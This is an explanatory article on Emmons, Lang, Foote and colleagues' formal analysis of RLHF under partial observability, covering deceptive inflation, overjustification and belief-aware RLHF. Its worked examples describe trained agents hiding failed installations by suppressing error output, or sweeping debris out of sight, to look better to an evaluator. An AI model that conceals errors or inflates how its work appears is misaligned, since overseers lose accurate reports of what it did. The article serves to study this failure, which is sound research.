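# Scott Emmons's formal counterexamples to reinforcement learning from human feedback

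## How RLHF learns from comparisons, and the assumption Emmons and his co-authors removed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. A program uses their choices to learn a numerical score for behaviour, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores highly. The method suits goals that are easier for people to recognise than to write down. OpenAI has used it for ChatGPT and Meta for Llama, and Anthropic trains its models with variants of it.

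Scott Emmons, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, asked what happens to RLHF when the people giving feedback see only part of what the system did. With five co-authors, he built small mathematical models in which RLHF runs as designed, with unlimited feedback, and still produces a system that does the wrong thing. Each model is a formal counterexample, meaning a fully specified case in which a method fails even though all of its stated assumptions, or all but one, hold. The main result, proved in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024), is that when RLHF goes wrong in this setting, the trained system makes its work look better than it is (deceptive inflation), sacrifices too much to show off good work (overjustification), or does both.

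Emmons explained the aim to Daniel Filan in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP. People worried about catastrophic risk from AI had long speculated about deceptive systems, mostly in philosophical terms, while companies were fine-tuning real products with RLHF. Emmons, who meant "speculation" as praise, wanted to know whether one could "mathematically pin down, in a precise way" how the feared failures would arise in that algorithm. Technical researchers from outside the field had begun to ask what the worries were based on, and he thought they deserved something concrete.

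Emmons shares credit for the counterexamples with his co-authors. Leon Lang proved the proposition about what RLHF learns from partial observations, along with the later results on how much an evaluator's feedback can reveal, and wrote most of the long appendix. Davis Foote proved the main theorem. Emmons and Foote conceived the project in parallel and defined the two failures together. Emmons also guided the project, helped develop the running examples, and supplied the conjecture and proof idea for one of Lang's theorems. Erik Jenner gave regular feedback and edited the text, while Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell advised.

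The preprint came out in February 2024, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS published the paper that year. Emmons included the result in his doctoral thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*. His later work includes a theoretical sequel, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), and experiments on monitoring the written reasoning of language models. MATS's mentor profile, *Scott Emmons*, lists his most recent post as research scientist at Google DeepMind.

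### Policies, trajectories and return

Suppose a robot has to clean a living room. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where each bit of debris lies. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, and it leads to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. The robot's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. Each run of the policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states from start to finish.

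In the model, a reward function represents everything the evaluator cares about by giving every state a number. The *true return* of a trajectory s, written G(s), is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards discounted. A higher true return means a better trajectory. Chance can make the same policy produce different trajectories, so policies are compared by their average true return, J. An optimal policy has the highest possible J.

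Nobody hands G to the robot. It exists only in the evaluator's preferences, and RLHF has to recover it from comparisons.

A very small version of the room has three possible trajectories. Debris starts on the floor and ends up in the bin, under the couch, or still on the floor. The couch comes from Emmons, who told Filan that as a child he was asked to clean the house when he wanted to go out and play, and that sweeping the dirt under the furniture was one way to get outside.

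### From comparisons to a score

To get from answers to returns, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that the evaluator is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose the better option more often the larger its advantage, by a fixed formula:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in return into a probability between 0 and 1. If two trajectories have equal returns, the evaluator has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The number β sets how reliable the evaluator is. When β is high, the evaluator nearly always chooses the trajectory with the higher return, even if the difference is small.

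Suppose the evaluator watches everything, and over many comparisons picks "debris in the bin" over "debris on the floor" 80% of the time. Running the formula backwards gives

G(bin) − G(floor) = (1/β) · log(0.8/0.2)

which is about 1.39 when β is 1. Had the evaluator picked the bin 99% of the time, the difference would have been about 4.6. So the frequency of the "wrong" answer carries information about how much better the right one is.

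The same inversion works for every pair. Comparing every trajectory with one reference, say the floor, determines G for all trajectories up to one unknown constant, the return of the reference itself. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, because adding the same amount to the return of every trajectory adds that amount to the J of every policy. An unknown β doesn't change it either, since it only rescales the returns. With full observation, RLHF therefore learns enough to find an optimal policy. Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this kind of guarantee in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), and Lang and colleagues take it as their starting point.

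In practice, engineers use a finite set of comparisons to train a neural network to predict the evaluator's answers. This amounts to fitting the formula by logistic regression rather than inverting σ directly. They then train the policy to get a high score from the network. The guarantee describes the result of this procedure when the data and the network are both good enough. The counterexamples show that RLHF can fail even in this ideal case.

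### What changes when the evaluator sees less

Lang and colleagues change one assumption, so that the evaluator sees *observations* instead of states. Under this *partial observability*, different states can produce the same observation. For example, if the owner of the living room sees only the open floor, they can't tell whether debris is in the bin or under the couch. Emmons gave Filan examples from AI products. Someone who asks a chatbot to name the first US president sees the whole exchange and can judge it. But someone whose assistant browses the web may see which pages it visited without seeing what was on them, and someone who asks for code may never read it.

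An evaluator in this position still cares about what really happened, and has to guess. The model represents the guess by a *belief*, B(s | o): the probability the evaluator gives to trajectory s after seeing the observations o. They then judge what they saw by its expected return, averaging G over the trajectories that might lie behind it. Write O(s) for what the evaluator sees when s occurs. The value they put on s is then

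G_obs(s) = the sum, over all trajectories s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

This is the *apparent return* of s. Let G(floor) be 0, G(bin) be 1.39 and G(couch) be −1, which is negative because someone will have to move the couch later. Suppose the owner, on seeing a clear floor, thinks it 90% likely that the debris is in the bin and 10% likely that it is under the couch. The apparent return is then 0.9 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1, or about 1.15, whether the robot put the debris in the bin or under the couch. If the debris is still on the floor, the owner can see it, so the apparent return is 0.

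The evaluator's answers follow the Boltzmann formula as before, with G_obs in place of G. This owner prefers a clear floor to a dirty one about 76% of the time. Now apply *naive RLHF*, the ordinary kind, which treats the answers as if they came from someone who saw everything. It inverts σ exactly as in the fully observed case, and what comes out is

(inferred return of s) − (inferred return of s′) = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)

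Naive RLHF therefore learns the apparent return, up to a constant, and treats it as the true return. The policy it trains maximises J_obs, the average apparent return, when it should maximise J. Foote conjectured this result and Lang proved it. J averages G over the trajectories a policy actually produces, while J_obs averages G over the trajectories the evaluator *believes* it produces.

The difference already matters in the living room. Suppose a robot carrying dirt to the bin spills it 5% of the time, leaving the floor as dirty as before, while sweeping the dirt under the couch never fails.

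| Policy | Average true return (J) | Average apparent return (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Take debris to the bin | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Sweep it under the couch | −1 | 1.15 |
| Leave it on the floor | 0 | 0 |

Using the bin is the best policy and using the couch is the worst, even worse than doing nothing. Naive RLHF picks the couch because it produces a clear floor more reliably. No one has programmed the robot to mislead its owner, and the robot doesn't need to know what an owner is.

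The derivation requires deterministic observations, so that a given state always looks the same. If observations were noisy, the evaluator's choice frequencies would be averages over many possible observations, and inverting σ would no longer return G_obs. The derivation also requires unlimited comparisons, so that the frequencies converge to exact probabilities. Finally, the learning system has to see the full state, although Filan suggested, and Emmons agreed, that seeing in finer detail than the evaluator would probably be enough.

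The learner must also be able to give any score to any trajectory. True return is a sum of rewards for single states, but apparent return need not be, because a belief about the whole trajectory can depend on how its parts fit together. A learner restricted to summing a reward for each state might learn something else, and Emmons told Filan that in some cases it could do better.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant of RLHF, trains the policy directly from the comparisons, without first learning a separate score. This still amounts to maximising an implicit score, and Lang and colleagues argue that partial observations turn that score into G_obs as well.

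### Where the fault lies

The failure is partly due to the owner being too trusting. If the evaluator's estimate always matched the truth, G_obs would equal G and this failure could not occur. Lang and colleagues also prove a weaker result. If the evaluator knows the policy and updates on the evidence as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would, J_obs equals J for that policy, though single runs may still mislead the evaluator. An owner who knew that the robot always used the couch would value a clear floor at −1.

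But that owner's belief changes whenever the policy does. In RLHF, people give their answers while the policy is still in training, before anyone knows what it will become, so the model holds B fixed while the policy varies. Good reasoning also cannot make up for a missing camera. In Emmons's extreme case, a robot goes into a room with no sensor. The person may have sensible expectations about what happens there, but their feedback will be the same whatever the robot does.

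A cleverer rule for answering the comparisons would not help either. The living room has the same structure as a three-action example in which Lang and colleagues drop the Boltzmann formula and let the evaluator answer however they like. Bin and couch look the same to the evaluator, so they get the same score whatever the answers are. If that score is higher than the dirty floor's, the couch policy wins because it never spills. If it is lower, the robot does best by leaving the mess alone. The bin policy can at best tie, which happens when clear and dirty floors score exactly the same.

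This is why Emmons and his co-authors keep the RLHF model's other assumptions so generous. There is one evaluator, whose values never change and who could judge any trajectory correctly if they saw all of it. Even the evaluator's mistakes help the learner, because an evaluator who never made any would always choose the better trajectory, and the learner would not find out how much better it was. The size of that gap matters when outcomes are uncertain, since a 5% risk of a spill is worth taking for a large gain but perhaps not for a tiny one. Emmons credits his colleague Cassidy Laidlaw with pressing this point about noisy choices.

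Filan found the assumption strange and was not sure that anyone could read exact strengths of preference off error rates. He thought asking people to compare gambles between trajectories was a more plausible way to recover the same information. But an over-generous assumption makes a counterexample stronger, as Filan suggested and Emmons agreed. If RLHF fails even when the noise in people's answers is perfectly understood and useful, nobody can attribute the failure to inconsistent answers.

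The treatment of belief is harder to defend as merely generous. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not compute expected returns, and that in a complicated environment people form beliefs about a few relevant features, not entire sequences of states. The formula for G_obs is therefore exact for an idealised evaluator but at best approximate for a paid rater.

Emmons told Filan that he studied partial observability partly because of differences in computation. A chess program that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent in a sense "sees" values that the opponent cannot, though both look at the same board. He added that the paper makes no precise claims about this kind of gap. Its theorems cover evaluators who lack observations, and whether they extend to evaluators who have all the observations but cannot work out what they mean is a separate question.

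## Hidden errors and unwanted logs: the two failures proved and worked through

The couch robot wins because its owner gives it too much credit. The owner also gives the bin robot slightly too little, because dirt could be hidden even when the floor looks clear. Lang and colleagues measure these two mistakes separately, and their main theorem follows from how the mistakes combine.

### Two errors and two failures

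For a trajectory s, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which apparent return exceeds true return. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short:

E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For any single run, at least one of E+ and E− is zero. A policy's E+ and E− are averages over its runs. The couch policy has an E+ of 2.15 and an E− of 0, while the bin policy has an E+ of 0 and an E− of 0.23.

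Both failures are defined relative to the truly optimal policy. A policy exhibits *deceptive inflation* if its E+ and J_obs are both higher than the optimal policy's. It exhibits *overjustification* if its E− and J are both lower.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons illustrated overjustification for Filan with another childhood chore. A child who is cleaning the house keeps walking through the living room with a broom, off the shortest route, so that the parents will see it. The parents now have a better idea of how much cleaning is being done, but the cleaning takes longer and interrupts their television. Correcting an underestimate is normally good, so under the definition's second condition it is a failure only if true return also falls. The name comes from the loosely similar "overjustification effect" in psychology, in which outside rewards reduce inner motivation.

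### Why at least one failure must occur

Whichever of the two errors is above zero accounts for the whole gap between apparent and true return, so G_obs(s) − G(s) = E+(s) − E−(s) for every trajectory. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E+(π) − E−(π)

Now let π* be a truly optimal policy and π the policy that RLHF produces, and suppose that π is not optimal. RLHF maximises J_obs, so π looks at least as good as π*, yet J(π) is lower than J(π*). The gap J_obs − J is therefore larger for π than for π*. By the identity, so is E+ − E−, which means

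[E+(π) − E+(π*)] + [E−(π*) − E−(π)] > 0

Since the two brackets have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive. If the second is positive, π has a lower E− and a lower J than π*, which is overjustification. If the first is positive, π has a higher E+ than π*, which is deceptive inflation if its J_obs is also strictly higher.

For that last step, the theorem assumes that π* is not one of the best-looking policies, which matters when there are ties. Suppose the robot never spills and the owner is certain that a clear floor means debris in the bin. Bin and couch then both look worth 1.39, and RLHF may select the couch. E+ rises from 0 to 2.39, but J_obs stays the same and neither policy has any underestimation error, so neither definition applies. Lang and colleagues omit the assumption when they restate the theorem in their appendix, and that version fails in this case. Counting ties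 as deceptive inflation would fix it.

### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main example takes place in a computer terminal. An AI agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on such cards. The evaluator sees only a log of what each command printed.

Installing the drivers always works and is worth +1. The CUDA attempt is worth +10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. If the agent makes the attempt openly, the log shows either a success message or an error. But the agent can also add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages but keeps success messages. A hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r, set to 1 here, is how much the evaluator minds the concealment itself.

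If the log reports the driver installation and nothing after it, either the agent stopped there, for a true return of 1, or it failed to install CUDA and hid the error, for a true return of −5. The evaluator's *suspicion* is the probability they give to the hidden failure. At a suspicion of 0.5, they estimate the return of this log as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. They correctly estimate the return of an open failure as −4.

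If the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Attempt CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The open attempt has the highest true return, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Compared with the open attempt, hiding errors lowers true return by half a point and raises apparent return by a full point. This is deceptive inflation because E+ and J_obs both rise.

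The outcome depends on whether silence looks better to the evaluator than an error message, which is worth −4. Silence looks worth 1 − 6 × suspicion, where suspicion is the evaluator's probability that a silent log conceals a failure. Silence therefore looks better, and there is an incentive to conceal failures, as long as suspicion is below 5/6, or about 83%. (For other values of r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r).) Above the threshold, RLHF produces the open attempt, as it should.

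Suspicion can do damage too. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 0.9:

| Policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Attempt CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

The agent should now stop after installing the drivers, but to this evaluator, stopping looks almost the same as hiding a failure. RLHF instead selects attempting the next install with errors visible. That attempt fails nine times in ten, but the evaluator can tell from the error message that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification because, compared with stopping, E− falls from 5.4 to 0 while J falls from 1 to −2.5.

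A more trusting evaluator wouldn't get the right behaviour either. Stopping is best whenever the chance of success is below 1/3, but an attempt with hidden errors always looks better to the evaluator, because it leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better one if it succeeds. No level of suspicion therefore produces an agent that stops. The agent hides errors when suspicion is below the threshold of 5/6 and makes doomed attempts when it is above.

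Lang and colleagues also simulated the example by fitting a reward model to a synthetic evaluator's choice probabilities and computing the best policy under that model. They fixed the chance of success at 0.5 and varied r and the evaluator's suspicion. The agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicts. The prediction held, at least in this example, even though their reward model could only score behavior by adding up a number for each state.

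### Unwanted logs, and both failures at once

In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python, then either stops or tries to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the ordinary command prints only errors, so a successful installation prints nothing. Adding the flag `--verbose` makes successes visible but fills the log with output the evaluator would rather not see. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth +5, a verbose success +4 and a failure −1. If half of all attempts succeed, the ordinary command is best, with an average of 2, compared with 1.5 for the verbose one.

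Silence can now mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried. If the evaluator thinks success is only 10% likely, they value silence at 0.5, and RLHF picks the verbose command. The agent then gives up half a point of true return to prove that it did the work, which is overjustification.

If the evaluator thinks a silent log is 90% likely to mean success, that log looks worth 4.5. The agent can get the full 4.5 by stopping after Python, with no risk of a visible error, so RLHF picks this policy. This is deceptive inflation, because E+ rises from 0 to 4.5. It is also overjustification, because E− falls from 0.25 to 0 while J falls from 2 to 0. RLHF never picks the ordinary command, which is the right one, whatever probability the evaluator gives success, because that command at best leaves the same silent log that stopping always leaves.

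The overjustification label is odd here, since the agent does nothing and reports nothing. Its underestimation error falls only because it no longer does any good work for the evaluator to underestimate. The couch robot counts as overjustifying for the same reason. So the formal definition covers much more than the child with the broom, and a policy can meet it without giving anyone any information.

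In these simulations the agent's behaviour again largely matched the theory, except in four settings where it used verbose logging when the formula predicted it would skip NumPy.

### Deception without intent

"Deceptive" is a strong word here, because the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't refer to the agent's knowledge or aims. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) includes an intention to deceive in its definition of deception and criticizes earlier definitions for omitting it. By that standard, the CUDA example doesn't show deception. Other researchers define deception by its effects. In Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* (2025), a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's, acts reasonably on it, and thereby benefits the sender. Deceptive inflation requires less, since its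 definition doesn't refer to the agent's beliefs.

Emmons told Filan that the omission was deliberate. He and his co-authors started from Peter Park and colleagues' plain-English definition of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. The rise in E+ represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents the goal other than truth. They wanted a definition that would cover behaviour learned by trial and error, without claiming that the agent can model the evaluator's mind.

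Under this definition, whether a policy is deceptive depends partly on how well the evaluator reasons, which is awkward. Emmons imagined a robot that opens the refrigerator door and an owner who concludes from this that it has cleaned the whole house. It seems unfair to blame the robot. He answered that the definition fits ordinary usage best when the policy results from optimisation. Training would favour opening the refrigerator only if this earned better feedback, and in that case the robot can fairly be blamed.

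That is a reasonable defence of the theorem, which concerns only policies that RLHF has selected. But it also means the theorem is narrower than many people's worries about deceptive AI, since it provides no evidence about systems that plan to deceive.

Filan suggested that it might matter who gives the feedback, since programmers may judge an agent's code better than other people would. Telling evaluators to hold accurate beliefs won't work, because their beliefs help determine the policy that the beliefs are about. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, if the agent hides its errors, every silent log comes from a failure, so an accurate evaluator would have a suspicion of 1. But that suspicion would produce an agent that never hides anything. Emmons and his co-authors considered choosing the evaluator's beliefs strategically, to get better behaviour from RLHF. This works at a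 50% chance of success, where any suspicion above 5/6 is enough, but no level of suspicion works at 10%.

### Compared with which policy?

While working on the definitions, Emmons and his co-authors tested them on thought experiments. In one, hardly anyone can say which name is on page 79 of a phone book, so a robot that read the book aloud would improve its owner's beliefs. To avoid classifying a robot that stands still as deceptive, the definitions count only errors about return, which leaves out facts the evaluator doesn't care about. They also compare each policy with the one that does the task best, rather than the one that teaches the evaluator most.

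Filan pointed out that the truly optimal policy might still tell the evaluator a great deal in ways that no realistic system could learn, and an ordinary policy might then count as deceptive merely for being less informative. Emmons had considered letting people choose their own reference policy, but he decided against publishing that version because the choice changes the meaning of the definition so much that people could easily misuse it.

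He also believed that the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference policy, and Filan suggested that listeners look for a small counterexample. The CUDA example provides one if the reference policy attempts CUDA without installing the drivers, which always fails, and hides the error. At a suspicion of 0.5, this reference has an E+ of 3 and an E− of 0. The policy that RLHF picks at a 50% chance of success has an E+ of 1.5 and an E− of 0. Compared with this reference, the RLHF policy exhibits neither failure, although it hides every error it makes. The reference doesn't have to be optimal, though, because the proof works for any reference policy that is truly better than the RLHF policy but looks worse.

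### Whether overjustification is a fault

Filan was not sure that overjustification is bad. Someone who worries about what an AI system might be doing out of sight, and who has to design the next one, may be glad that it works harder to show what it has done. Emmons largely agreed. He wouldn't call overjustification a new danger, and accepted that it can be seen as a loss that comes with caution. He found it somewhat hopeful that the same training that rewards a system for hiding its failures also rewards it for revealing its successes. Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where people take on a burden to prove that they have some quality. Emmons replied that in overjustification the burden falls on the evaluator.

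Whether it is fair to count the lost return as a failure depends on what true return includes. It covers everything the evaluator cares about, so if a clear record is worth the effort of providing it, the policy that does so has the higher J and is not overjustifying. But rewards in the model belong to states within a single run, and much of the value of oversight comes later, when a developer uses what they have learned to build a better system. An example that leaves out this later value overstates the net loss from openness. Even so, it is hard to see what the evaluator gains from the doomed CUDA attempts, which reduce return by 3.5 points to rule out a cover-up.

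Leaving out later events can also understate the harm of deception. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on judging AI advice by how it turns out, criticises Lang and colleagues for confining the user's interests to the interaction. They do not analyse what happens when a misled user later acts on a false belief. In the CUDA example, they chose the number for the harm of a hidden error.

### How much the theorem adds

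The theorem's proof is bookkeeping. E+ and E− together make up the whole difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is, so if a policy looks no worse than the optimum but is worse, at least one of them must differ between the two policies. The substance is in the premise that RLHF maximises J_obs when the evaluator sees only part of what happened, and in the examples, which show that this can go wrong in a task as ordinary as installing software. The theorem sorts the resulting failures into two kinds.

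The result also applies only when RLHF misses the optimum, and RLHF sometimes finds it. A large error doesn't show that a policy is bad, either. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among four actions, *a* to *d*, in which the evaluator can't tell outcome *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. In one version, *a* is the best outcome, but attempts at it usually end in *d*, the worst. The right choice is *b*, and RLHF picks it, even though the evaluator overrates *b* because it could be *a*. In another version, *b* is a disaster. RLHF avoids the excellent *a*, which looks just like *b*, and picks *c*, which is better than it looks but still the wrong choice.

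The theorem doesn't give the size of the failure either. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by restating the result as an inequality. If a policy's evaluation error is J_obs − J, the RLHF policy's error must exceed the optimal policy's by at least the true return lost. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, the excess is 1.5 and the loss is 0.5. If evaluators misjudged every policy by at most ε in either direction, RLHF could therefore lose at most 2ε. Applying this bound would still require estimating ε for real evaluators.

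Filan wanted a theorem quantifying how much deception falls as the evaluator's information improves. He noted that it couldn't just count bits of information, because the exact shade of a robot's arm takes many bits to describe and is useless to know, while one bit is enough to tell whether the robot has gone on a murder rampage. Emmons thought the trade-off could be quantified, but the paper doesn't do so. How often trained models mislead people in this way is an empirical question, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute one of the studies that claimed to show such behavior.

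The theorem applies beyond RLHF, the method named in the paper's title. The proof uses RLHF only once, to establish that π looks at least as good as π*. Filan suspected that the same trade-off would arise under any method that selects what looks good to people who can't see everything, even if the system itself isn't trying to look good. Emmons thought so too, though he wanted to check the mathematics, and the proof shows they were right. For example, a buyer might watch several finished robots at work and choose the one that seems best. If another robot was actually better but seemed worse, the chosen robot exhibits at least one of the two failures compared with the better one. This broader result also doesn't require a given state to always look the same, because Lang and colleagues need that assumption only to show that RLHF maximises J_obs.

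## Two further cases: a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs, and an assistant that shares the person's goals

Naive RLHF goes wrong in the installation examples because it treats the evaluator's guesses as facts. Emmons and his co-authors studied three possible remedies: improving the guesses, telling the learner how the evaluator makes them, and, more drastically, replacing training for approval with an assistant that shares the person's goals. The first two fix some of the examples but not others, and even an assistant that shares the person's goals sometimes has reason to hide things from them.

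### A better-informed evaluator

An evaluator who knows the policy and the environment, and reasons perfectly, estimates the policy's average return correctly, so J_obs equals J. Lang and colleagues prove this by showing that if the evaluator's probabilities are right for this policy, averaging them over the observations the policy produces gives the true distribution of trajectories. Suppose the owner of the living room knows that the robot uses the bin 90% of the time and the couch 10%, and never spills. They value every clear floor at 1.15, which is 0.24 too low in nine runs out of ten and 2.15 too high in the tenth, so the errors cancel on average.

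This result doesn't depend on the observations. Lang and colleagues point out that someone who knew this much could give correct feedback without looking, by working out the policy's expected return. RLHF also needs a way to tell good trajectories from bad ones, which the result doesn't provide. The owner still gives a bin run and a couch run the same value, so their answers wouldn't train the robot to stop using the couch.

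Answering the comparisons differently doesn't help either, because naive RLHF must give two outcomes the same score if the evaluator can't tell them apart, as the earlier three-action example shows.

### What the answers leave open

A learner that knows B can give such outcomes different scores. *Belief-aware RLHF* looks for a return function that would lead someone with the evaluator's beliefs to give the answers the evaluator gave, but there may be many such functions.

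In the living room, the true returns are 1.39 for the bin and −1 for the couch. An owner who thinks the bin is 90% likely values a clear floor at 1.15, as would an owner with the same belief whose returns were 0.39 for the bin and 8 for the couch. The two owners would answer every comparison alike, but the second wants the debris under the couch. Even with unlimited feedback, the learner can't tell which of them it is working for.

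Lang and colleagues call a return function *feedback-compatible* if it would produce exactly the evaluator's choice probabilities. The *ambiguity* is the set of changes to the return function that no feedback from this evaluator could reveal. Each such change must average out to zero, under the evaluator's belief, for every observation they could make. Some assignment of rewards to single states must also be able to produce the change, since the learner knows that true return is a sum of such rewards.

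To put this in symbols, write B as a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory, so that B·G lists the value the evaluator puts on each observation. Write Γ for the operation that turns state rewards into returns. Then

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

where ker B contains the changes that B averages to zero, and im Γ contains the return functions that state rewards can produce. The theorem is that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

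G̃ = G + G′ + c

for some G′ in the ambiguity and some constant c.

The short proof starts by inverting σ, which recovers the difference in value between any two observations and so fixes B·G up to a constant. G̃ therefore fits the answers only if B·G̃ and B·G differ by a constant. Because each row of B is a probability distribution and sums to 1, subtracting that constant from G̃ leaves a function that differs from G only by a member of ker B. With full observation, B changes nothing, so ker B contains only zero and the earlier guarantee for ordinary RLHF follows as a special case. The theorem also covers noisy observations, which the result about J_obs does not.

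### Why CUDA stays ambiguous and NumPy does not

In the CUDA example, a successful installation has a total return of 11 whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the log looks the same in both cases. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely when they see a success. If the return is raised by 20 for a success with suppression and lowered by 20 for one without, the returns become 31 and −9. These still average 11, so the evaluator's comparisons don't change.

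The best policy does change. If the installation succeeds half the time, a learner with these returns calculates an expected return of 13 for hiding errors, 1 for stopping after the drivers and −6.5 for the open attempt. It would train the agent to hide its errors despite having a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. The opposite change, which adds 20 to the return for a successful open installation, fits the answers equally well and would produce an agent that installs openly.

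In the NumPy example, the learner can work out the return of stopping after Python from other logs, even though stopping there leaves the same log as quiet success. The difference in value between "Python installed, then a NumPy error" and "a NumPy error and no Python" is the value of installing Python. Adding that to the value of an empty log, which in this example always means that the agent did nothing, gives the return of stopping after Python.

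The learner can then infer the rest from the silent log. An evaluator who thinks quiet success is 10% likely values the silent log at 0.5 more than stopping, so the learner computes 0.5/0.1 = 5. An evaluator who thinks it is 90% likely values the log at 4.5 more, and 4.5/0.9 is also 5. The learner gets the right answer from either evaluator, although both mislead naive RLHF. This calculation assumes that true return is a sum of state rewards. Without that assumption, the NumPy example would be ambiguous too.

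### A trial with a synthetic evaluator

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware RLHF in four settings of these examples. They followed the same procedure as in their simulations of naive RLHF, using a synthetic evaluator's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of trajectories, except that they built the correct B into the learner's formula. Ten training runs gave the same policy each time.

| Setting | Best policy | Naive RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Ambiguity |
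|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | Install openly | Hide errors | Hide errors | Yes |
| CUDA, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | Stop after the drivers | Install openly | Stop after the drivers | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% success, belief in quiet success 0.9 | Ordinary command | Stop after Python | Ordinary command | No |
| NumPy, 50% success, belief in quiet success 0.1 | Ordinary command | Verbose command | Ordinary command | No |

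Belief-aware RLHF found the best policy in three settings and naive RLHF in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the second CUDA result to luck, since the feedback there doesn't determine the return function. A large margin may be part of the explanation, because once the drivers are installed in that setting, stopping is truly better than either way of attempting CUDA by at least 3.5 points. In the first CUDA setting, the open attempt is better than hiding errors by only 0.5, so a smaller error in the learned returns is enough to change the choice.

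The two NumPy results are then the only remaining support for the theory, and they come from a learner that knows B perfectly. The trial shows that the calculation works, which is all Lang and colleagues wanted from a proof of concept.

Belief-aware RLHF also does not improve the evaluator's judgement. In the second CUDA setting, stopping still looks worse to the evaluator than the open attempt. A developer using the method would have to train the agent towards behaviour that the evaluator rates lower, based on a theory about why the evaluator is wrong.

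A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs could also do worse than naive RLHF. In the same setting, an evaluator who thinks open and error-suppressed successes are equally likely would give the same answers if the return were 50 lower for open successes and 50 higher for error-suppressed ones. A learner that settled on those returns would hide errors and get a true return of −3.4, compared with −2.5 for naive RLHF. Lang and colleagues give their own example in which using some of the return functions that fit the feedback leads to worse results than naive RLHF. They suggest looking for learners that act cautiously when several return functions fit.

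### Getting the beliefs right

Nobody would know B exactly in practice. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about it do limited damage. If the assumed belief matrix is off by at most ρ, for small enough ρ, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where G̃ is the return function that fits the feedback best under the mistaken beliefs, and Q depends on how well the evaluator's beliefs separate one return function from another. This is the theorem for which Emmons supplied the conjecture and proof idea. It also limits how much true return the resulting policy can lose.

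The NumPy example shows why Q matters. If the evaluator thinks quiet success is 10% likely and the learner assumes 12%, the learner infers that quiet success is worth about 4.2 instead of 5 and still picks the ordinary command. If the learner assumes more than 12.5%, it infers a value below 4 and picks the verbose command, as naive RLHF does. If the evaluator actually thinks quiet success is 90% likely, even a learner that assumes 100% infers 4.5 and chooses correctly. The same small mistake about B can therefore lead the learner to the wrong command with one evaluator but not with another.

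Finding B is the larger obstacle. Beliefs differ from person to person, and even for a perfectly rational evaluator, the developer would have to know what policies that person expected before seeing anything. The developer can't infer B from the comparisons either because, as Lang and colleagues note, a learner can't infer both a person's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions. In a complicated environment, nobody assigns a probability to every possible trajectory.

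Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address that last problem. They suppose people think in *features*, such as whether a program works or a proof is correct. Each trajectory has each feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of those degrees, each weighted by how much the person likes that feature. The belief model records how strongly the person believes each feature is present when they see a given observation.

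Emmons had told Filan that the original theorems did not cover someone who sees an entire mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. The new model also covers this case, treating the person as having complete observations but mistaken beliefs about features.

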